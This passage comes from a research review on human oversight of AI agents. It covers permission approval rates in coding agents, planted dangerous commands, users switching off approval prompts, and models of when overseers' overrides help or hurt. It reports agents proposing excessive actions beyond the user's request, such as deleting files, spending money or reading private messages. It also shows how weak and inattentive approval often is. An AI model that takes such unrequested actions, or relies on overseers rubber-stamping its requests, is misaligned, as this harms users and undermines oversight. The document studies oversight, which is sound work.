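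| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer correctly | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The new interface did not help participants reject more wrong answers, according to counts derived from the researchers' published averages. Participants made two more correct judgements with it, both because they no longer rejected correct answers by mistake. Those who accepted a wrong answer did so with more confidence. Participants also seemed to find errors faster, but with so few of them this could be due to chance.

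The interface marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown, based on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. The interface made the agent's evidence easier to find, but added nothing that could contradict it. Participants could also search the web, and many repeated the task by hand, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces.

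### Actions that look helpful

Yan studied decisions in which fatigue and missing evidence probably mattered less. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, an airport trip and the paperwork afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions, each described in plain language with any amount, recipient or data involved. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for. The session took about 11 minutes.

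Participants in one group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a language model approved eight routine actions and passed the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. A third group set rules in advance for whether the assistant could act freely, had to ask, or could never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

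This is how often each group approved the seven excessive actions when the software asked them:

| Action | Asked about every action | Asked after filtering by a model | Asked because of their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
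| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

In Yan's study, people who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the excessive ones and allowed 94.1 per cent of the necessary ones. Anthropic's testers blocked only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. Excessive actions made up 39 per cent of the proposals in Yan's study, while each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command. The difference in blocking rates is consistent with people missing rare errors more easily, but the studies also differed in their participants, the wording of the requests and the length of the sessions.

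Not every approval in the table was a mistake. Yan counts an action as excessive if the user's instructions did not cover it, even if it does no harm. A call to the airport to confirm a flight may well leave the traveller better off, and approving it would then be right under the definition used for right and wrong actions. If that call is excluded, the share of excessive actions approved by people who decided on every action falls from 40 to 32 per cent.

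Participants' earlier answers are better evidence of error. Before the simulated day, they answered questions about how the assistant should handle particular actions. In the group with standing rules, the software later asked about 56 excessive actions that the same person had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them. These actions may have looked more acceptable during the trip than in a list of questions because they then had a purpose. Reading bank transactions, for example, would help with the travel budget.

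Filtering out routine requests did not make people more careful. Seven of the ten requests that the model passed on were for excessive actions, compared with seven of 18 when participants saw everything. Yet participants approved slightly more of the filtered requests, which suggests that they did not treat requests as warnings. They may not have realised that each filtered request was more likely to be excessive.

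Participants who set standing rules blocked 97 of 245 excessive actions, or about 40 per cent. After statistical adjustment, this rate was 20 percentage points lower than in the group that decided on every action. Participants set 81 per cent of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved most of the requests that followed. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, 133 had a participant's explicit approval, so few resulted from permissive rules.

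Some of the high approval rate reflects who received the requests. A person who was sure she did not want the assistant to read her messages could choose "never" and would not see the request. But such rules also blocked actions automatically, so this selection alone would not reduce the total number blocked. Participants may have felt that their rules already protected them and looked at each request less critically. Yan's experiment cannot test this explanation, and because the groups differed in several ways at once, it cannot isolate the effect of writing rules.

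Yan also assigned some later participants only to the rules group, to enlarge it. Among those who joined before this change, the rules group and the group that decided on every action differed by 25 points, though only 16 of these participants had written rules. The participants had no money or private data at stake, which may have made them more willing to approve actions in all three groups. Participants in every group, including the one that blocked least, reported a strong sense of control.

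People who approved too much also refused actions they needed. Those who decided on every action approved an average of 2.8 of the seven excessive actions and refused about 0.6 of the 11 necessary ones. If their refusals had been independent and equally likely for each necessary action, almost half of these participants would have refused at least one. In a task like the database move, one such refusal can do harm.

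## How much of what agents propose people accept in practice

Programmers approve almost every command that AI agents ask to run, but they discard much of the code that the agents write. Anthropic published approval rates for Claude Code in August 2026, when it announced a new default setting. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers used Claude Code and other agents on public projects. Depending on the unit, these sources put the compliance rate anywhere between 50 and 97 per cent:

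| Unit | Accepted | Overridden or challenged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to run a single action | 97% | 3% | Anthropic |
| Turn, counting only interruptions | 95.5% | 4.5% | Baumann and colleagues |
| Plan | 61% | 39% | Anthropic |
| Line of code written by the agent | 59.4% | 40.6% | Baumann and colleagues |
| Turn, counting interruptions and complaints | 49.8% | 50.2% | Baumann and colleagues |

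A *turn* is everything the agent does in response to one message from the user. All of these figures come from programming, where people can test a result before they use it. In fields where checking takes as much expertise as doing the work, people may supervise agents quite differently.

### Commands and plans

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code by default asked users for approval before running a command or modifying a file, and users approved 97 per cent of these requests. Anthropic does not give the number of requests, the period they cover or the differences between users, so a few very active users may heavily influence the figure. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93 per cent. The rate may have risen because users became less careful, the agent improved or the mix of requests changed.

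Users can change that mix by writing rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking. If a programmer who refuses three out of 100 requests exempts 60 routine commands that she always approves, her measured approval rate falls from 97 to 92.5 per cent, although she allows and refuses the same commands as before.

Plans differ from other proposals because each contains many choices and the agent has not yet acted on any of them. A user who wants a different approach can easily say so. Baumann and colleagues found that people often intervene at this point. Claude Code's step for submitting a finished plan made up only 0.1 per cent of all actions, but it was the last action before 14.7 per cent of interruptions.

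A user who rejects a plan may still continue with the task. If every user asked for revisions until the plan was acceptable, a 39 per cent rejection rate would mean that agents wrote about 1.6 versions of each plan on average, and every task would eventually go ahead.

### Code that survives

Programmers save their work in *commits*, recorded versions of a project. Baumann and colleagues used logs from Entire, a tool that links each session with an agent to the resulting commits. They replayed the agent's edits in order, tracked the origin of every line and checked which of the agent's lines were in the commit. They then calculated two rates:

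coding efficiency = agent's lines in the commit / all lines the agent wrote

code survival rate = agent's lines in the commit / agent's lines remaining after its own rewrites

Coding efficiency was 59.4 per cent and the survival rate was 65.4 per cent. Neither is quite a compliance rate. The survival rate excludes code that agents rewrote themselves, typically because the user had objected to it, so it leaves out some overrides. Coding efficiency includes those overrides, but also corrections that the agent made unprompted. Users left about 30 per cent of all the agents' lines out of their commits, which accounts for most of the loss.

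Both rates are probably too high. If a user abandons everything the agent did, there is no commit, so the session is missing from the data. Baumann and colleagues also excluded sessions in which people wrote all the committed code themselves, including any in which they had discarded the agent's code. If abandoned sessions accounted for another fifth of all agent-written lines, coding efficiency would fall from 59 to about 48 per cent. The rates could also be too low, because a user may delete a line and then write something similar elsewhere, but this error seems small. When the researchers examined 100 deletions, they found no trace of the deleted code in 92 of the commits.

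The 589 programmers in the data had all chosen to publish their logs, and about 16 per cent of the sessions came from Entire's own project. The researchers could match lines to sessions unambiguously in only 47.7 per cent of cases. Coding efficiency was 44.3 per cent in the first release of the data, in April 2026. By September the number of sessions had more than tripled, and Claude Code's share had fallen from 85 to 69 per cent. The increase in efficiency may therefore be due to new participants as much as to better agents.

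People may keep an agent's code without approving of it. In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99 per cent of the committed code, 65 per cent of the agent's lines survived, compared with 56 per cent in sessions where the user wrote more of the code. The agents may have done better work in the first group, but Baumann and colleagues point out that the users may also have checked it less.

### Interruptions and complaints

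In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5 per cent of turns. In one example, a user asked the agent to update a project's description file, and the agent started running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

After another 45.7 per cent of turns, users pushed back in their next message. Baumann and colleagues calculated this figure using a language model, which read each message with the conversation before it and classified the user as correcting the agent, rejecting its work, reporting a failure or moving on. The model's classifications matched human judgements on whether a message was pushback at all in 79 of 100 test cases. If the model was equally likely to misclassify pushback and other messages, the true share would be about 43 per cent.

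The definition of "correcting" matters more than these errors, because it includes supplying missing information and changing the requirements halfway through, and a user may do either without objecting to anything the agent did. Users interrupt for equally varied reasons. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, they wanted to provide missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent, and the user had changed the requirements in 5 per cent.

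Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, show that a language model can easily overcount conflicts between programmers and agents. They analysed 20,574 sessions, including some from the first release of SWE-chat. A model flagged 29,896 apparent conflicts, but a second check confirmed only 54 per cent of them. In some of the others, the model had flagged agent behaviour to which the programmer had not objected.

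Conversation logs also miss conflicts in which programmers silently ignore the agent's work or edit the code themselves, so Tang and colleagues excluded these cases. The logs showed a resolution for only 9 per cent of the confirmed conflicts. In the rest, the user may have fixed the problem by hand, accepted the result or given up.

A large part of the gap between 50 and 97 per cent comes from the choice of unit. The SWE-chat data contain about two million actions and 229,000 user messages, or roughly nine actions per message. If each interruption or complaint concerned one action, users challenged about 6 per cent of all actions, which gives a compliance rate of 94 per cent. But users complain after the turn has ended, when all of its actions have taken effect. To override an action, the user has to undo it, and later actions may have built on it.

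### Experienced users and switched-off requests

As people gain experience with agents, they more often let them run without manual approval, but they also interrupt them more often. Anthropic's February 2026 study followed people who had signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with about 750 did so in over 40 per cent. Interruptions rose from 5 per cent of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9 per cent among experienced users.

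Anthropic's explanation is that new users check actions beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users look more compliant than beginners when compliance is measured by approvals, but less compliant when it is measured by interruptions.

The study cannot rule out other explanations. Manual approval was the default, so some beginners may not have found the other settings yet. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Users who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study had to average about five a day, and they may have worked differently from the start.

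People also supervise individual actions less closely in complex work. On Anthropic's public API, a person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 per cent of those on the most complex, such as writing a compiler.

By June 2026, many users of Claude Code had switched off at least some approval requests. Among users of the command-line version, 49.5 per cent had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without approval, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five per cent allowed all shell commands, and another 43 per cent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. Sixty-two per cent had at some point skipped all requests or told the software not to ask again about a shell command, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions began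 with all requests switched off. The 97 per cent excludes actions that ran because users had switched off requests.

That figure describes manual approval, which is no longer the default on most plans. Since August 2026, new sessions on individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which a separate model reviews each action and blocks risky ones. The agent then usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval. Users in auto mode see far fewer routine requests, so their approval rate is not comparable with the earlier figure. At the payroll company Gusto, which adopted auto mode early, the model blocked something in about 10 per cent of sessions.

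### When developers check and when they do not

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. When asked how they handled permission requests, with more than one answer allowed, 48 per cent said they read them carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is higher.

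Respondents paid more attention when an action could do damage or seemed out of place:

- 77 per cent checked more carefully when the agent wanted to write, delete or obtain greater privileges.
- 64 per cent checked more carefully when a request was unexpected.
- 31 per cent were more careful at work than on personal projects.

Ninety-eight per cent of respondents were more willing to grant agents read-only access than other permissions. However, 62 per cent said they would never let an agent see sensitive data, and 56 per cent said they would never give one administrator access.

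Deadlines can override these habits. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver something, so they let the agent generate the code and released it without reading it once it worked in a test. Another said they skipped requests because clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

The 17 developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues varied how closely they checked the agent's work depending on the project. One approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would ask exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes built only for demonstrations.

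When they did review the agent's work, they often checked something easier than the code. Some read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan. Others relied on passing tests or skimmed a summary of the changes. Several trusted the agent when they knew too little to judge its work. One had no experience with a particular software library and felt they had to accept the agent's way of using it.

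Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, when agents were much less capable. Even so, both studies suggest that an approval rate combines different kinds of decisions, since the same developer may study one request, skim the next and approve a third without reading it. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. A user who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or in a hurry.

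### Approval, coincidence and compliance

Approval is a poor measure of compliance even when people read every request, because they can change their minds. Suppose an agent asks to create five files of 20 lines each. The user approves all five, then deletes two before she commits her work. Her approval rate is 100 per cent, but only 60 per cent of the agent's lines remain.

A refusal can be equally misleading. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues questions every request to delete something and, if the deletion is justified, prefers to do it personally. A log would record an override even though the person made the deletion the agent proposed.

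Compliance is harder to measure when people approve what they would have done anyway. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet note that if an algorithm recommends a person's existing practice, the result is the same at every compliance rate. An observer who sees a doctor prescribe the recommended drug therefore cannot tell whether she followed the advice or would have chosen that drug without it. Statisticians call this an *identification problem*, in which different values of an unknown quantity would produce the same data.

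In their five-state example, which is an extreme case, the doctor's own policy and the recommended one differ only until the patient recovers or the treatment fails. After that, both leave things as they are. A doctor who ignores the algorithm entirely therefore departs from it only twice. She chooses the usual drug (State 3) when the algorithm recommends the new one, then moves to recovery (State 4) when it recommends State 5. If the task lasts 100 periods, her other 98 decisions match the recommendations, although her true compliance rate is zero.

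The same problem affects permission requests. Let *m* be the share of proposals that match what the user would have done herself, and suppose she approves all of these. Let *k* be the share she approves among the rest. Then

approval rate = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *k*

An approval rate of 97 per cent is compatible with very different values of *k*:

| Proposals that match the user's own choice (*m*) | Approval of the other proposals (*k*) |
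|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 80% | 85% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 95% | 40% |
| 97% | 0% |

For the harm from partial compliance, *k* matters more, because that harm can arise only where the agent's policy differs from the user's. If the user approves each step with a probability of 97 per cent, the plan that switches an online shop to a new database before copying the missing records has an expected value of 0.36. If she would have done neither step herself, and approves only 70 per cent of such steps, the expected value is −3.71. If she would have done both steps herself, she approves both, and the plan is worth the full +1. Her overall approval rate could be 97 per cent in all three cases.

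Researchers can't distinguish compliance from coincidence unless they know what people would have done without the proposal. In experiments on advice, they can ask for a first answer. But when the advice matches that answer, they can't measure its influence. Logg and colleagues' measure of the weight people give to advice, for example, then has a denominator of zero. With agents, asking for a first answer would also remove much of the benefit, since people use agents partly to avoid working out each step themselves.

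Researchers can instead propose something that the user would almost certainly not have chosen. Anthropic did this in an experiment by planting dangerous commands, so the 86 per cent of testers who approved them were not just approving what they would have chosen anyway. But this method measures compliance with bad proposals, and people may treat unfamiliar but sensible ones differently.

### How many sessions contain a refusal

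Even if users refuse only 3 per cent of requests, most sessions can include a refusal. If a user decides on 50 requests per session and approves each independently with a probability of 97 per cent, she would approve all of them in about 22 per cent of sessions (0.97⁵⁰) and refuse at least one in the other 78 per cent. With ten requests per session, she would refuse at least one in about 26 per cent of sessions.

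However, the decisions are unlikely to be independent, because people differ in how readily they refuse. If half of users approve everything and the other half refuse 6 per cent of requests, the overall approval rate is still 97 per cent, but only about 48 per cent of 50-request sessions contain a refusal.

Refusals also tend to cluster within a session, because an agent may propose a rejected action again in another form and the user may reject it for the same reason. If refusals always came in threes, about 40 per cent of sessions would contain a refusal. The likelihood of a refusal also depends on the action and on how many requests the user has already answered.

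Each of these patterns reduces the number of sessions with a refusal, but the remaining refusals can still do harm. In the database example, the half of users who approve everything would get the full value of +1 from switching first. The other half, who approve 94 per cent of steps, would get an expected value of −0.24, so they would do better to leave the database alone. Someone who looked only at the average approval rate of 97 per cent would wrongly conclude that both groups gain.

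## When overrides depend on what the agent does

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's theorem on rare overrides assumes that overrides happen at random, independently of earlier ones. But overseers usually have reasons for overriding. They examine a deletion more closely than a backup, become suspicious after an error and are less attentive after 50 requests. Overrides are *dependent* when their likelihood varies with what the agent proposes, how it presents the proposal or how it has behaved before. Dependent overrides can lead to a much better or much worse result than random ones at the same compliance rate.

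### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 3.1 in Grand-Clément and Pauphilet requires that the person follow the advice with the same average probability θ in every state, and that her decision in each period be independent of her decisions in all the others. The condition allows decisions for different states in the same period to be linked, because a task is in only one state at a time.

Independence matters because the result of a task depends on combinations of decisions. In the database example, switching an online shop to a new database and then copying the missing records is worth +1, while switching without copying is worth −20. An overseer who approves each step independently with 90 per cent probability approves both in 81 per cent of cases. If her decisions are linked, that share can range from 80 to 90 per cent, and the plan's value changes with it.

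The researchers also consider other kinds of override:

| How overrides occur | What Grand-Clément and Pauphilet establish |
|---|---|
| At random, independently over time | The combined policy with a constant θ gives the correct return |
| At random, with a rate that differs by state or by state and action | Standard methods still find the best advice |
| In the worst possible way, but with at least probability θ of compliance everywhere | The best advice is the same as for a constant θ |
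| In the worst possible way, with compliance in only a limited number of states | Even approximating the worst result is computationally hard |
| At random, but linked over time | Unknown, apart from one special case |
| In reaction to the advice itself | They conjecture that the problem is intractable |

The second row covers some realistic behaviour, such as when doctors may be more willing to overrule an algorithm if a patient is critically ill, or when people may more easily accept a recommendation that is close to what they already do. Designers who know how often people follow advice in such cases can account for this when calculating recommendations.

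In the third row, an opponent chooses the person's compliance in each state and period, anywhere between θ and 1. The worst the opponent can do to the best advice is choose θ every time. But this holds only for advice that already allows for overrides. In the five-state medical example with λ = 0.5, a doctor who follows half of the advice designed for full compliance has a return of 0.275. If she follows half of it in States 1 and 2 but all of it in State 3, where it is bad, she complies more but her return falls to 0.15.

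The minimum also has to hold at every moment, not just on average. An overseer who approves everything for nine days and refuses everything on the tenth averages 90 per cent compliance, but her probability of compliance on the tenth day is zero.

In the last row, a person's compliance may rise or fall as she sees how good the advice is. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet expect that if advice and compliance influenced each other at every step, no practical method could find the best advice for complex tasks. They also point out that any rule for how compliance changes must assume a cause, such as distrust or missing information, and may assume the wrong one. Simple cases can still be solved with arithmetic alone.

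### Separate decisions

Suppose first that proposals do not affect one another and that refusing one leaves the overseer at her status quo. Let *g* be the gain from letting a proposal go ahead, which is negative for a bad one. Let *a* be 1 if she approves and 0 if she refuses. The value of working with the agent is then the average of *a* × *g*, and by the definition of covariance

value = θ × mean gain + covariance of approval and gain

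Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high at the same time. Here it is positive if she approves good proposals more readily than bad ones, zero if her approvals are unrelated to quality, and negative if she approves bad proposals more readily.

In an invented example, 90 per cent of an agent's proposals gain 1 and the other 10 per cent lose 5, so the mean gain is 0.4. Three overseers each approve 80 per cent of the proposals:

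| Overseer | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | θ × mean gain | Covariance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves blindly | 80% | 80% | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Is discerning | 85% | 35% | 0.32 | +0.27 | 0.59 |
| Approves every bad proposal | 78% | 100% | 0.32 | −0.12 | 0.20 |

Approving everything would be worth 0.40. The discerning overseer therefore adds 0.19 by refusing some proposals, while the blind one loses 0.08.

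When there are only two kinds of proposal, the covariance has a simple form. Let *w* again be the share of bad proposals, *h* the share of these that the overseer refuses and *f* the share of good ones that she refuses. With *G* for the gain from a good proposal and *L* for the loss from a bad one,

covariance = *w* × (1 − *w*) × (*G* + *L*) × (*h* − *f*)

Her contribution thus depends on the difference between her hit rate (*h*) and her false-alarm rate (*f*). In the example, the covariance is 0.54 × (*h* − *f*). At 80 per cent compliance, her refusals do more good than harm only if the covariance exceeds 0.08, so she must refuse bad proposals at a rate at least 15 percentage points higher than good ones.

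None of the three overseers does worse than her status quo, which has a value of zero here. An overseer who approves every bad proposal loses 0.5, and she would do worse than the status quo only if she approved less than about 56 per cent of the good ones, since 0.9 × 0.556 offsets that loss. In general, an overseer does worse only if her approval rate for good proposals is less than five-ninths of her rate for bad ones. Only a remarkably poor judge would do this. For example, the participants in Yan's simulated day who decided on every action approved 94 per cent of the necessary actions and 40 per cent of the excessive ones.

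Harm is more likely when bad proposals are rare but very damaging. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous and the others gain 1 each. Approving everything does harm on average if a dangerous command loses more than 99. Anthropic's testers approved 86 per cent of dangerous commands, and users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of all requests. If one overseer had both rates, the loss needed for harm on average would rise only from 99 to about 111. She would refuse dangerous commands more often than others, but not by enough to provide much protection.

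### Sequences of decisions

In a sequence, it also matters which refusals occur in the same task. Four overseers of the database move could all have an average compliance rate of 90 per cent:

| Pattern | Switches approved | Copies approved after a switch | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses at random | 90% | 90% | −0.99 |
| Refuses only copies | 100% | 80% | −3.20 |
| Refuses only switches | 80% | 100% | +0.80 |
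| Approves both steps or neither | 90% | 100% | +0.90 |

If *s* is the share of switches she approves and *r* the share of copies she approves after a switch, the expected value is *s* × (21*r* − 20). It is positive whenever *r* is above 95.2 per cent, however many switches she refuses. An overseer can safely refuse many switches if she always lets the agent finish once it has begun, but it is not safe to approve every switch and then sometimes refuse the copy. An overseer might well do this, because the switch may be one short command while the copy reads every customer's record.

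The last row is the special case that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet can solve. They imagine a person who is reluctant to change course during a task and therefore follows either all of the advice or none of it. Her expected return is

θ × return with full compliance + (1 − θ) × status quo

This is an average, so it cannot fall below the status quo if the advice is better than her own practice. In the five-state example with λ = 0.5, a doctor who follows all the advice for nine patients in ten and none for the tenth has an average return of 0.545. The average return is 0.50 without advice and 0.455 for a doctor who follows nine recommendations in ten at random. The best advice for the first doctor is also the same at every compliance rate, so its designers do not need to know how often she will follow it.

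Dependence over time can therefore remove the harm completely, but it can also make it worse.

### Whether people know when to defer

Experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and both together give some indication of the covariance. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 such experiments. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as is usual in partial compliance.

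| Comparison | Average difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Together, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

The third row is good evidence that people can tell when to follow advice. If they had followed a weaker adviser at random, they would have done worse than they did alone. They did better, so they must have followed it mainly where it was right and they were wrong.

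The fourth row is harder to interpret. When the AI is better than the person, even refusing its recommendations at random usually gives a result between what each would achieve alone, so doing worse than the AI alone does not mean that the person refused the wrong recommendations. People in these experiments still did 0.74 standard deviations better with the AI than alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at recognising when to trust it. They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used an AI with the same accuracy for different tasks:

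| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The covariance formula supports this reading if each final answer was either the AI's or the one the person would have given alone. In the bird task, replacing a person's answer with the AI's would lower accuracy by eight percentage points on average, but access to the AI raised it by nine, so the covariance must have been at least nine points. In the hotel review task, a person who accepted a random 78 per cent of the AI's answers would also have reached 69 per cent accuracy, so discernment is not needed to explain the result.

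Overseers of capable agents may increasingly resemble the people judging hotel reviews. If the agent is much better at the task than they are, they may have no good way to identify its errors. They could still benefit from using it, but their overrides would lower its performance.

A newer analysis covers generative AI, which includes language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the results included the AI's performance alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

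Both analyses suggest that partial compliance leaves people better off than their status quo on average. This is reassuring for separate decisions but is weaker evidence about long tasks, because all but 34 of the results in the 2024 analysis come from tasks in which people chose between fixed options. In a picture classification task, for example, classifying one picture badly does not make the next one harder.

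Discernment also depends on whether the person and the AI make the same mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups combining doctors and AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because their errors differed systematically and cancelled each other out. The study used over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. An overseer benefits less from this effect because she usually sees the agent's proposal before forming her own view. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are then more likely to agree with the AI.

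People may even make errors with a recommendation that they would have avoided alone. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), participants, including experts in machine learning, tended to follow wrong recommendations. The questions with wrong recommendations were no harder than the others, since participants who answered without recommendations did about equally well on both kinds. When the recommendations were wrong, people with a strong background in both mathematics and machine learning did better than most other groups.

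### How the proposal reaches the overseer

An overseer's approvals can also depend on how an agent presents its proposals. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. If an agent's bad proposals are as fluent as its good ones, an overseer who judges by fluency will tell them apart no better than one who refuses at random.

Stated confidence is more useful when it is accurate. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to predict whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. Most saw predictions from a model that was right 80 per cent of the time, and some of them also saw either the model's confidence or its accuracy for similar people. These figures were suitably low for about half of the model's errors and misleadingly high for the other half.

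| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and a reminder that the model is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar individuals | 81.5% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |

Participants given either kind of specific information did slightly better than the model. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, they were less likely to follow a wrong prediction when the model's confidence was appropriately low, but more likely to follow one when its confidence was too high. The information therefore made their overrides depend more on how confident the model appeared. This helped here because the model's confidence was low for enough of its errors. If its confidence had been high for every error, the same information would probably have lowered participants' scores. The group without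 predictions took part in a separate batch, so the comparison with it is less reliable than those between the other groups.

People may also be more likely to follow a prediction they asked to see. *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 545 people in total, one on classifying emails as genuine or fraudulent and the other on classifying noisy photographs. In each experiment, one group chose when to see a model's prediction, and the other saw it when an algorithm estimated that it would help. People followed the email prediction in 96 per cent of cases when they had requested it and in 85 per cent when it appeared automatically. For photographs, the figures were 93 and 91 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

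People probably ask for help when they are unsure, which alone would make them more willing to accept it. But whatever their cause, the refusals in the email task lowered accuracy. Participants who saw automatic predictions classified 82 per cent of emails correctly, and would have reached 85 per cent if the model's answer had replaced theirs each time it appeared. Like these predictions, an agent's permission requests arrive unasked, although an overseer who has set the agent a task did ask for the work.

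The same researchers also used data from earlier experiments, including a rare case in which advice seems to have made people worse at separate decisions. People who always saw the model's prediction classified about 76 per cent of emails correctly, compared with 79 per cent for people who never saw it. Either the model was less accurate than they were or they followed it on the wrong emails. For photographs, advice raised accuracy from about 77 to 85 per cent.

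In the model in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), people mind an error more if they made it against advice. Suppose a risky option gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails, while a safe option yields 0. A person should choose the risky option whenever the chance of failure is below 50 per cent. If she would feel an extra loss of 2 for failing after the algorithm had recommended the safe option, she will choose the risky one only when that chance is below 25 per cent. Between 25 and 50 per cent, she follows the advice even though her own information favours the risky option. Her compliance rate rises, but her results get worse because she makes fewer of the overrides that were worth making.

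An overseer may behave the same way if she expects blame for ignoring an agent's warning. If she instead expects blame for whatever she approves, she might refuse good proposals to protect herself.

### Trust and the agent's record

An overseer's trust in an agent depends on how its earlier proposals turned out, and that trust affects how she treats the next one. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) models how people check an AI assistant's work, starting from automation research in which people checked a system's advice more after seeing it make a mistake.

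A long run of correct proposals, by contrast, can make an overseer less discerning. Suppose an overseer at first approves 95 per cent of good proposals and 30 per cent of bad ones, but after a month approves 99 per cent of good ones and 90 per cent of bad ones. In the example where one proposal in ten loses 5, her compliance rate rises from 88.5 to 98.1 per cent, but the average result per proposal falls from 0.71 to 0.44, close to the 0.40 she would get by approving everything.

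In a sequence, the timing of a visible error also matters. Suppose the overseer of the database move normally approves 97 per cent of steps, which gives the plan an expected value of 0.36. After the switch, customers start to complain that their orders have disappeared. If she loses so much trust that she approves the next step, the copy, only 60 per cent of the time, the expected value falls to −7.2. Her suspicion is understandable, because a visible failure is evidence that something is wrong with the agent, but it comes just when the copy would repair the damage.

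Gradual changes in trust do less harm within a single task. If an overseer's trust changes over weeks and a two-step database move takes ten minutes, she will treat both steps in much the same way, so she is more likely to approve both or neither. Her compliance then varies mainly between tasks, where the variation does little damage.

### Feedback on approvals only

De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, prove that an overseer's trust may never settle at the right level, even after many decisions, if she learns whether a recommendation was right only when she acts.

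The model concerns repeated yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to take a biopsy. The decision maker does not know whether the machine is better or worse than she is, so she starts with some belief about this and updates it after each biopsy. She follows the machine's recommendation when she is fairly confident in the machine, and her own judgement when she has little confidence in it. In between, she may take a biopsy only when both favour it, or whenever either does.

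A numerical example shows how this can mislead her. Suppose the machine could be either of two kinds. The better kind flags 90 per cent of the patients who need a biopsy and 10 per cent of those who do not, while the worse kind flags 70 and 20 per cent. The machine is in fact the better kind, and 100 of 1,000 patients need a biopsy. Each result is evidence for or against the machine being the better kind, according to how likely that result would be with each kind. The table gives this evidence in natural logarithms so that it can be added up.

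| What happens to the patient | Patients | Evidence that the machine is better | Does the doctor see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine recommends a necessary biopsy | 90 | +22.6 | Yes |
| It recommends an unnecessary biopsy | 90 | −62.4 | Yes |
| It correctly advises against a biopsy | 810 | +95.4 | No |
| It misses a patient who needs one | 10 | −11.0 | No |

The evidence as a whole strongly favours the machine, totalling +44.6. But a doctor who follows its recommendations sees only the first two rows, which add up to −39.8. She sees as many unnecessary biopsies as necessary ones and concludes that the machine is poor. She never finds out about the biopsies it avoids, which are its main strength.

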